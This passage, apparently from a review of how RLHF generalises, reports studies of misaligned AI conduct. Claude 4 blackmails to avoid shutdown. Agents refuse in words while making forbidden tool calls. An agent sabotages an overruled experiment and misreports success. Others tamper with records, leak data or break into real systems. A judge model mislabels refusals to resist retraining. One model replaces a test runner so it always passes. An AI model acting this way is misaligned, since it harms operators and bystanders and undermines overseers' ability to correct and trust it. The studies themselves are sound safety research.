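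The gain also came with a loss of variety. For articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football, the model trained on pseudo-labels opened all three summaries with "The article discusses". The same sequence of stock phrases appeared in about 10% of its summaries, close to the teacher's rate, but in only about 0.2% of human-written ones. A judge who sees one summary at a time won't notice the repetition, because each reads well enough by itself.

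### Better answers, less variety

RLHF reduces variety even without pseudo-labels. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another. RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than SFT summaries, but contradicted one another about as much. RLHF also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but did not have this last effect, so the reward model alone can't explain it.

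According to the formula for the ideal policy, a larger KL penalty should make the summaries more varied, because it keeps the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. In practice, a larger penalty made the summaries less varied and generally worse. Kirk and colleagues don't explain why.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning as one minus the average similarity between summaries of the same text. Variety was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.24 after DPO, and 0.07 to 0.08 after DPO, KTO or ORPO with pseudo-labels. PPO and GRPO preserved more variety with the same pseudo-labels, at 0.22 and 0.25.

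This may not matter much for news summaries, since a reader needs only one good one. It matters more for stories and brainstorming, and it limits how far users can steer a model. The evidence comes from short texts. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference for instruction-following models, though they suspect their measures don't work well on long responses.

### Transfer between languages

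InstructGPT's story in French was a hint that the effects of preference training carry over to other languages, and two studies from 2024 measured this. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons in one language and used it to tune a policy in another, for summarisation and open-ended dialogue. In the best cases, people preferred the tuned model's output to the untuned model's more than 70% of the time. Sometimes a reward model trained in a different language produced a better policy than one trained in the target language.

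In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach tested the policy's role in transfer by training multilingual models with DPO on English pairs only. For mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. Transfer between two languages was better when a model could match sentences in one with their translations in the other. This fits the view that an update affects other prompts to the extent that the model represents them similarly to the training prompts.

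Toxicity may be an unusually easy case, because a model can reduce it by avoiding certain kinds of text. Earlier studies found only limited transfer between languages for other safety tasks.

### When a program checks the answer

Verifiable rewards let researchers study the policy by itself, because a program that checks mathematics doesn't become less accurate when the topic changes. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models with the models they had started from, using 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, and subjects that need more background knowledge, such as law, finance and medicine. Most had trained on mathematics or code. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere.

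Individual models varied widely around these averages. Ten of the models improved in their own domain and six improved outside it. One coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points on code and lost 23 on everything else, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same project gained about 25 on code and 24 elsewhere.

The 18 models differed in their data, algorithms and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on 40,000 problems in mathematics, 40,000 in code and 40,000 in other subjects:

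- The version trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points there and also improved at code, but got worse at the knowledge-heavy subjects, for an average loss of 1.8 points outside mathematics.
- Training on code improved code and made the knowledge-heavy subjects worse.
- Training on the other subjects improved mathematics, of all things, while the model got worse at the knowledge-heavy benchmarks themselves.

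Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. Mathematics and code both use strict logical steps, so practice at one helps with the other, whereas legal questions call for looser reasoning that they think includes those steps. That would explain the direction of transfer, but not why practice on knowledge-heavy questions made a model worse at them. The losses aren't inevitable. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics instead, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere.

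Some of the scores probably reflect the format of the answers. One finance model was trained from a Llama model that scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions to answer with yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far higher, so the scoring program presumably failed to recognise most of the answers. The finance model's drop to 1.3% is therefore weak evidence about its medical knowledge.

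These results don't carry over directly to human preferences. A mathematics checker rewards correct results, and the methods that produce them may be useless for reading a contract. Raters reward clarity, politeness and doing what the user asked, which apply to almost any prompt, so preference training could well transfer more widely. It could also transfer worse, because a learned reward, unlike a checker, can be wrong on unfamiliar material. The measures also differ, since Hu and colleagues counted correct answers, while the studies of summaries counted preferences, which can rise through style alone.

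Two models in the sample were trained on material closer to what RLHF usually covers. The one trained to follow instructions gained 7 points in its own domain and 13 elsewhere, while the one trained for chat lost 26 points in its own domain and 5 elsewhere.

### Reward on one label, refusal on another

Training on one task can make a model worse at another, although poor transfer usually means only that the training helps little. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model that shows this harm. They gave a small Gemma model easy multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions were identical under both labels.

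First they used SFT to teach the model two patterns of behaviour. In one, the model introduces itself as Alice, answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B. In the other, it introduces itself as Bob, answers questions labelled B and refuses those labelled A. After this training, the model used each name about half the time, whichever label the question had.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

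The arithmetic is simple if one assumes that each pattern gets 60% of its own questions right. With Alice and Bob equally likely, the model scores 30% on both labels. On A, Alice's average reward is 0.6 and Bob's is zero, so each update makes Alice more likely. Once the model is Alice 90% of the time, it scores 54% on A and 6% on B, and once it is always Alice, 60% and zero. (Preliminary runs that sampled answers at random did show a rise on A from 0.30 to 0.60. The main figures come from the model's single most likely answer.)

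The model came to refuse questions labelled B as part of the pattern that scored best on A, although the reward included nothing for refusing them. The model also didn't learn any science, since the original Gemma model had already answered 65.1% of questions correctly before the researchers split its behaviour in two.

Barzdukas and colleagues got similar results with other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and with two different question sets in place of the labels. In another version, the labels were years, and the model had learned patterns of answering questions up to some year and refusing later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent prompts would therefore not improve its accuracy on the next year's prompts.

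The set-up is artificial. The researchers deliberately put the harmful patterns in, marked the prompts with explicit labels and had the model announce which pattern it was following. They present the result as proof that such a failure can happen, and it gives no estimate of how often it happens in ordinary training. The reward was based on whether answers were correct, not on human preferences. For something similar to occur by itself, a model would need to have learned a pattern of behaving well on prompts like those in training and badly on others, and to tell the two kinds of prompt apart reliably.

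### What the mathematical guarantees assume

Two papers from early 2026 prove limits on how far the results of RLHF can fall short on new prompts, and both limits depend on coverage.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow the reward model to be wrong. They also allow for reward shift, which means that the policy in use meets prompts and writes responses in different proportions from those in the reward model's training data. Their central result on this is

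average reward error in use ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training data)

The factor C measures coverage. It is based on a ratio for each combination of prompt and response, which is its probability in use divided by its probability in the training data. C is the square root of the average squared ratio over the training data. If the probabilities in use match those in the training data, C is 1.

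Suppose a tenth of the labelled prompts concern news and the rest Reddit posts, but the two are equally common in use. If nothing else differs, C is 1.67. If news makes up only 1% of the labelled prompts, C is 5.0. A reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 could then be off by as much as 0.5 on average. With no news in the labelled data, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

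Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in the policy. The second factor grows with optimisation. In the Great Wall example, moving from the starting model to the ideal policy makes the second factor 1.32 at β = 1 and 1.82 at β = 0.5. More labels on unfamiliar prompts reduce the first factor, and new labels on the policy's current responses reduce the second.

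The bound is a worst case and doesn't account for the reward model's ability to generalise. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the reward model had no labelled news summaries but still judged them well, because it could apply what it had learned from Reddit. Developers also can't calculate the bound for a real system, since it requires the reward model's error relative to people's true preferences, which comparisons don't reveal directly.

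In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) assume that the reward used in training has no errors and is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, such as accuracy and politeness. They also assume that the training prompts cover those features more completely as their number grows. Coverage matters because the policy could not learn how much politeness is worth if all the available responses to the training prompts were equally polite. Under these assumptions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the best policy for the training prompts falls short of the ideal on new prompts by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of training prompts. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve the shortfall.

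Both papers also assume that the prompts used to optimise or evaluate the policy are a random sample of those it will receive in use. A developer who trains on label A and deploys on label B violates that assumption, so neither guarantee rules out what happened to the Gemma model.

Distributionally robust training is meant to prepare a model for a shift. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the preference pairs. The robust version minimises the highest average loss that could result from changing the proportions of the pairs within set limits. If 90% of the pairs concern Reddit posts, with an average loss of 0.3, and 10% concern news, with an average loss of 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.36. With equal proportions it would be 0.60, so a developer whose limits allow this mix has much more reason to reduce the loss on news, though the loss on Reddit posts may rise. Karouzos and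 colleagues mention robust methods for learning from preferences but did not include any in their comparison. Reweighting can't help with a kind of prompt that is missing from the data, because there are no such pairs to weight more heavily.

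## Does good behaviour learned in chat hold when a model acts as an agent?

Good behaviour learned in chat does not reliably hold when a model acts as an agent. Models that refuse a harmful request in conversation sometimes carry it out once they have tools. Anthropic's Claude 4 models, whose safety training was almost entirely chat, resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. A fairly small amount of better training data later removed most of this misbehaviour. The most efficient data was itself chat, so adding tools to the training data can't be the only remedy.

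An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a company database. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request (a tool call), and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step and may continue like this for hours.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that alignment training usually compares two text responses to one short prompt, which is quite different from agent work. In chat, a person reads the response before acting on it, whereas a tool call can take effect at once. An agent also gets much of its information from files and messages, and may come across a harmful option that nobody asked for. If the user only asked it to answer some emails, a model that has learned to recognise harmful requests won't find one to refuse, because the request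 itself is harmless.

Long tasks also give a model more opportunities to go wrong. If a model had a 1% chance of doing something harmful at each decision, and the decisions were independent, it would do so at least once in 63% of tasks with 100 decisions.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The simplest test is to give a model the same harmful request with and without access to tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with 384 requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. With tools, the model could place trades, retrieve patient records or change a student's grade.

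The five open models tested refused between 44% and 76% of the requests in chat. Of the requests it refused in chat, Command R 7B made an unsafe tool call on 10% when it had tools, the lowest rate of the five. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, at 52%. Command R's low rate is weak evidence that it is safe, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

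The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the wording changed too. The versions with tools specified which tool the model should use, and this may have made it less likely to refuse.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the models' internal activations along a direction that earlier research had linked to refusing. In four of the five models, activation along this direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activation predicted unsafe calls. When the researchers restored activation to its level in chat, between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model. Usually the model stopped calling tools altogether instead of making a safer call. What these models had learned about refusing in chat thus had some influence on their tool use, but not enough to prevent unsafe calls.

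Newer and larger models show a similar gap. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of the leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes refused in their text while making the forbidden tool call. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while requesting patient records and exporting a regulatory document. Without special safety instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the others in 21–33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls 11–24% of the time.

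All the models did better when told to check whether each action was authorised. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 31% to 73%. Even so, 219 runs combined a refusal with a forbidden call. Some of these may be less contradictory than they seem, because the researchers scored the text written after the last tool call. A model that looked at the data and then declined to go further would count as refusing in words and acting anyway.

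*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an even larger difference, from no violations in text-only chat to violation rates as high as 85% with tools. These studies show that behaviour in chat is a poor guide to behaviour with tools. We can't infer much about the cause from them, because the researchers did not control how the models had been trained.

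### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic could later investigate the cause of this behaviour in its own models.

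Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data for teaching helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was standard chat-based RLHF data, with no agentic tool use. They considered three explanations for the blackmail:

- The safety training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
- The behaviour was a side effect of training for other abilities.
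- The safety training did not cover such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including stories about rogue AIs.

Kutasov and colleagues think the third explanation is largely right. Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and so did stories about well-behaved AIs, which changed the model's expectations before any safety training. Reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks then reduced it further, and also reduced it in a baseline model without these improvements. The model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They take this as a sign that the model was continuing a story about some other AI.

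The reinforcement learning result is good evidence against the first explanation, because rewards that encouraged blackmail should have made it more common. It is less informative about the second, because these runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. A more relevant result is that a base model fine-tuned only on generic chat transcripts, with no reinforcement learning of its own, already chose blackmail more than 60% of the time. The behaviour can therefore arise without training for other abilities, although the transcripts came from an earlier reinforcement learning run and might have carried over some of its effects.

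The success of the remedies is weaker evidence. Good safety data could suppress blackmail whatever had caused it.

### Examples with reasons

Kutasov and colleagues compared remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often, on average, it misbehaved in three kinds of fictional test: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour |
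|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons for the actions | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | not stated | 19% |

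The team first tried training on examples close to the tests. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically. An AI judge removed the transcripts in which the AI acted unethically, and the team trained on the roughly 10,000 that remained. Although all of these showed the right action, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

Choosing transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude, was poor at judging what was appropriate in such situations. If so, the preference model had the same gap in coverage as Claude, and further optimisation against it would not have closed the gap.

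For the next version, the team generated the responses with added instructions, such as to act transparently and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the model trained only on the responses. These responses discussed the ethics of the choice instead of just passing over the bad option, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

The advice data was the most efficient. Three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas modelled on the tests. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, someone responsible for the cybersecurity of a power grid asks how far to relax a rule requiring human approval for large defensive measures. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks what went wrong when an earlier automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to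 speed up approval without giving software more authority.

The model's behaviour in the blackmail scenario changed accordingly. In one transcript from before the training, it called blackmail an ethical grey area and went ahead with it because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. In a transcript from after the training, it considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and concluded that the company had the right to shut it down.

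In the final step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to its starting level, so the questions alone contributed little.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions. Their experiments support this but don't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. Rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the explanation, and the added instructions also specified particular values, such as honesty and deference to people. A stricter test would keep the same decisions and delete only the reasons.

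The comparison also shows that training on examples that closely resemble a test can make the test less useful as a warning without solving the underlying problem. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. In a broader automated audit of the experimental models, the one trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

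Nearly all these runs used supervised fine-tuning because it allowed faster experiments. The team says the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, but gives no figures. The results are therefore better evidence about what safety data should contain than about RLHF as an algorithm.

### Tools that the model never needs

One of the team's experiments did use reinforcement learning. They started with ordinary chat tasks in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to get around the model's safeguards. In some of these tasks, they left the user's message unchanged but added tool definitions and made the system prompts longer and more varied. The tools were never useful for the task, and a user was always present.

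Including these tasks made the model improve somewhat faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. The post's introduction calls the improvement substantial, while its results section calls it small but significant. The tool definitions and the new system prompts were added together, so it is unclear which helped. Still, training with irrelevant tools can apparently teach a model that its usual standards also apply when tools are present.

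In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found broader transfer from conversations. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations about subjects such as health, law and business, and rewarded its responses using written criteria for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 outside tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, while scores fell significantly on three.

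Scores improved on a test of deceptive tool use, among others, although the researchers had not specifically trained for good behaviour with tools. In another experiment, they trained a model only on conversations about health, and it cheated less on impossible coding tasks. It scored 0.40 against 0.14 for the comparison model, where a higher score means less cheating.

The improvements came from the reward rather than the conversations. Seven of the ten tests the researchers checked improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when they kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead. Anthropic similarly found that the advice prompts achieved little without carefully written responses.

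More frequent refusals explain part of the gain. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, by 16 percentage points on deceptive tool use, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But the model also scored higher on tool use when neither model refused. The rewards came from written criteria instead of raters' choices, so the experiment shows what conversational reinforcement learning can do but doesn't test the effect of ordinary human ratings.

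Both companies improved agents' behaviour by training on conversations alone, so a lack of tool data can explain only part of what was wrong with Claude 4's safety training. The training may also have lacked conversations about conflicts between a goal and an ethical limit, or good explanations of how to handle them.

### When a model has already learned to cheat

Good behaviour is harder to instil through chat training if a model has learned bad behaviour elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where such cheating worked.

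The model learned to cheat and, according to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training, including attempts to sabotage safety work. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* reports that standard RLHF then restored good behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have thought the problem was solved. As with the small Gemma model and its labelled questions, the reward improved behaviour only on the kind of prompt that training included.

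In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov summarise the work and report that three measures helped: more varied RLHF prompts, preventing the cheating, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked.

Researchers outside Anthropic have found the first part of this chain hard to reproduce. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models learned to cheat in most set-ups, but their wider misbehaviour varied greatly between tests. In the worst run, the average misalignment score was about 15%. Most of this came from a 71% rate on one test,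 in which the model could frame a colleague. The rates on the other tests listed for that run were between 3% and 11%.

Golechha and colleagues also found that the KL penalty could hide the cheating. With the penalty, a model still cheated, but its written reasoning often described an honest attempt at the problem. Without it, the reasoning mentioned the cheating openly, and wider misbehaviour was more common.

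Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a more varied set of coding tasks and let them discover the flaws on their own rather than from documents. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet training had essentially no effect on either model's results on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study.

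One possible reason is that the models were not trained on documents about reward hacking. A model that reads such documents may learn to treat reward hacking as a single trait that goes with a malicious character, while a model that finds its own tricks may learn only the tricks. Both models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so they were not simply immune. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too concentrated on software.

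The two studies suggest that learning to cheat does not always lead to wider misbehaviour. Neither tested how well chat-based RLHF corrects such misbehaviour, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment remains the main evidence on that question.

### What remained in the summer of 2026

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Opus 4.5 has been trained with the methods from *Teaching Claude Why*, and that Opus 4.5 scored zero on the original tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for new failures in leading models from six companies. They tested the models in fictional workplaces where another AI played the people, and used GPT-5.5 to classify the results. The table shows how often some of the models failed in three of these scenarios, out of 20 runs each.

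| Model | Secret sabotage | Open but unauthorised interference | Tampering with records | Leaking confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

The first two columns come from a scenario in which managers have overruled an AI research agent's objection to an experiment on another model. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a data file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect. It reported success and admitted the change only when a colleague asked directly. Other models more often put the experiment on hold without permission but told the team.

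In the third column, a founder who is closing a company wants help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the payment from a company file but refused to rewrite the board minutes to show that the board had approved it. In another run, it secretly warned the investors from the founder's laptop.

In the last scenario, a company publishes a misleading safety result and tells its AI assistant to drop the matter. Models leaked information themselves in only 9 of 260 runs, but 7 of the 13 models did so at least once. In a separate run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but its email was blocked. It then helped a frightened employee word a question about the result for a channel shared with safety researchers at other companies.

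In the case studies, some models helped with wrongdoing. Others recognised it, or thought they did, and acted against the people they worked for when they could have openly refused. Teaching a model ethical reasons might reduce the first kind of failure but increase the second. The case studies can't show whether it does, because they compare finished models whose training differed in many ways. Opus 4.8 did fairly well at avoiding both failures, so the two aims are at least compatible.

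In a fourth set of tests, directly relevant to training with AI feedback, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for instance to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of cases. When the prompt said that the opposite label would have this effect, it gave the wrong label to the same transcripts in 3% of cases.

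A stricter definition of compliance corrected most of Opus 4.8's mislabelling, and the model then chose the correct label 92% of the time. Offering an option to decline helped less, and Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 17% of cases. Models from other companies mislabelled far less under the original instructions, at 1% to 14%, but the transcripts all involved values that Claude models are especially likely to defend. A developer who uses such a judge to produce preference labels could get systematic errors on the behaviour the training is meant to change.

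These figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use, because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. A low rate may only mean that they did not find a version that would have made that model misbehave. The samples are also small, so a model that never failed in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that the situation might be an evaluation in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, more than any other model's. Its secret sabotage was only slightly more common in those runs. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. A score of zero on the blackmail tests may therefore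 partly reflect the model recognising the test.

Kutasov and colleagues tried the remedies mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, with the company's own data and tests, and they warn that other developers might get different results. They also don't expect the remedies to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

In four later incidents, which Anthropic investigated, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that they had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. The conditions were unusual because the task was to hack something and the normal safeguards were off. The company's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe,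 partly because none had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning later reduced the tendency to explain away evidence on a test that was not part of the training.

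## How precisely can developers and users control the result?

Developers can usually change a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, but the size of the change is hard to set in advance, and other traits often change with it. Users can get a usable answer from a tuned model by describing what they want. It is harder to make the model answer as a particular person would, or to get the range of answers a population would give, and post-training often makes this harder still.

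Developers control the result during training through the data, the rewards and β, which limits how far the policy can move from the original model. Users control it afterwards through the prompt. Both can get too much or too little of the change they wanted, as well as side effects. For example, someone who asks for a text that is harder to read may get one that is also more formal.

### Weighing two rewards

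A reward model that scores overall quality fixes the balance between qualities such as helpfulness and caution. To adjust the balance, developers typically train a separate reward model for each quality and add up the scores with weights that sum to one, as *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes. With weight w on helpfulness, the combined reward is

r = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × caution

Suppose a user asks how to get a glass splinter out of a foot. The model can give bare instructions (helpfulness 4, caution 0), give instructions with a warning about when to see a doctor (3 and 3), or only recommend a doctor (0 and 4). The starting probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%. At β = 1 the ideal policy is:

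| Weight on helpfulness | Bare instructions | Instructions with warning | Only "see a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 44% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 49% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 34% | 62% |

Changing the weight moves the policy in the expected direction, but the percentages can't be predicted from the weight alone. They also depend on the scale of the scores. If the helpfulness scores were twice as large, equal weights would act like a weight of 0.67 on helpfulness with a smaller β.

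Some compromises never earn the highest reward, whatever weights the developer chooses. If the response with a warning scored only 1.5 on both qualities, its combined reward would be 1.5 at every weight, while the better of the other two responses would always score at least 2. A developer who chose equal weights would get one of the two extremes 79% of the time.

Training a new policy for every weighting of the objectives takes a lot of compute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes an approach that takes less, which is to train one model per objective and combine them. Rewarded Soups, for example, averages the models' parameters in the desired proportions. Another approach is to train a single model that takes the desired balance as part of its prompt.

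### How closely does the model follow the setting?

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, tested a method of the last kind, Multi-Objective Control (MOC). They put the weights at the start of each prompt and trained a Llama model with PPO on the weighted reward. A second term penalised the policy when its average scores differed too much from the requested weights. They trained on 11 settings, from all weight on one quality to all weight on the other, for two pairs of qualities: humour and helpfulness, and harmlessness and helpfulness.

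The main measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the results come out in exactly the same order as the settings.

| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate model for each setting | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Desired scores in the prompt, trained by SFT | 0.78 | 0.91 |

A tau of 0.78 means that about 11% of pairs of settings came out in the wrong order. The separate models covered only five settings, so their perfect score is weaker evidence than MOC's score. MOC's results were more spread out than those of the other methods, and it still worked with weights not in its training set.

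This shows that the direction of control was reliable, but gives little evidence of its precision. A model that barely changed between weights of 0.1 and 0.8 and then changed abruptly could still have a tau of 1. Reward models rather than people scored the responses, so a setting for "humour" controls whatever the humour reward model scores highly.

Developers can also fit the reward to each user instead of averaging over people with different tastes. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which one network estimates a person's tastes from a few of their comparisons, and the reward model takes this estimate as an extra input. The researchers report a 10–25% improvement over existing reward models on language datasets with conflicting preferences. The method needs some comparisons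 from each user, but no personal information about them.

### Written rules instead of ratings

A developer can also write principles for what counts as a good response and have a model apply them. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's original constitutional training did this. A model trained to be helpful first answers harmful requests. A copy of it criticises each answer under a randomly chosen principle, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds, a new model trains on the revisions. This model then writes pairs of responses, a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and these choices are the feedback for reinforcement learning.

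Rubrics are more specific, because each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. Suppose the rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for saying when to call a doctor, 3 for saying that the dose depends on weight, and −4 for recommending aspirin. The reward is the total weight of the good criteria met and the bad criteria avoided, divided by the total weight of all criteria, ignoring minus signs. A response that says when to call a doctor, leaves out the dose and doesn't recommend aspirin gets (5 + 4)/12 = 0.75. If it also recommends aspirin, it gets 5/12 ≈ 0.42.

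The developer can see why the second response scored lower and can edit the rubric, whereas a preference pair records only which response won. Written rules are therefore more transparent than preference pairs, but this transparency has limits. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a developer who tells a model to be fair has no good way to predict what it will do in a new context, because that depends on what the model has learned "fair" to mean.

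He, Nadeem and colleagues give "minimize harm" as an example of an ambiguous rule. A judge model might count only physical harm or include emotional and reputational harm, and might switch between the two readings from one response to the next. The researchers also put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. When a couple wanted to go out during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked them in the lift. Rules can also conflict. In one public exercise to draft principles for AI, people proposed both that AI should accept all races, religions and sexual orientations and that developers should not train it on "the principles of DEI".

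The researchers tried rewriting ambiguous rules and telling a panel of judge models how to interpret them. Both remedies made the judges more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chats, but consistent judges can still share a reading that the developer did not intend.

Specific criteria leave less room for interpretation, but graders still misapply them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on rubrics for medical and scientific questions and checked the grader's decisions against those of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the reward rose sharply, but much of the rise was false. Early in the medical run, the three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the grader newly marked as met, and this share reached 65% by the end. With a better grader,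 GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

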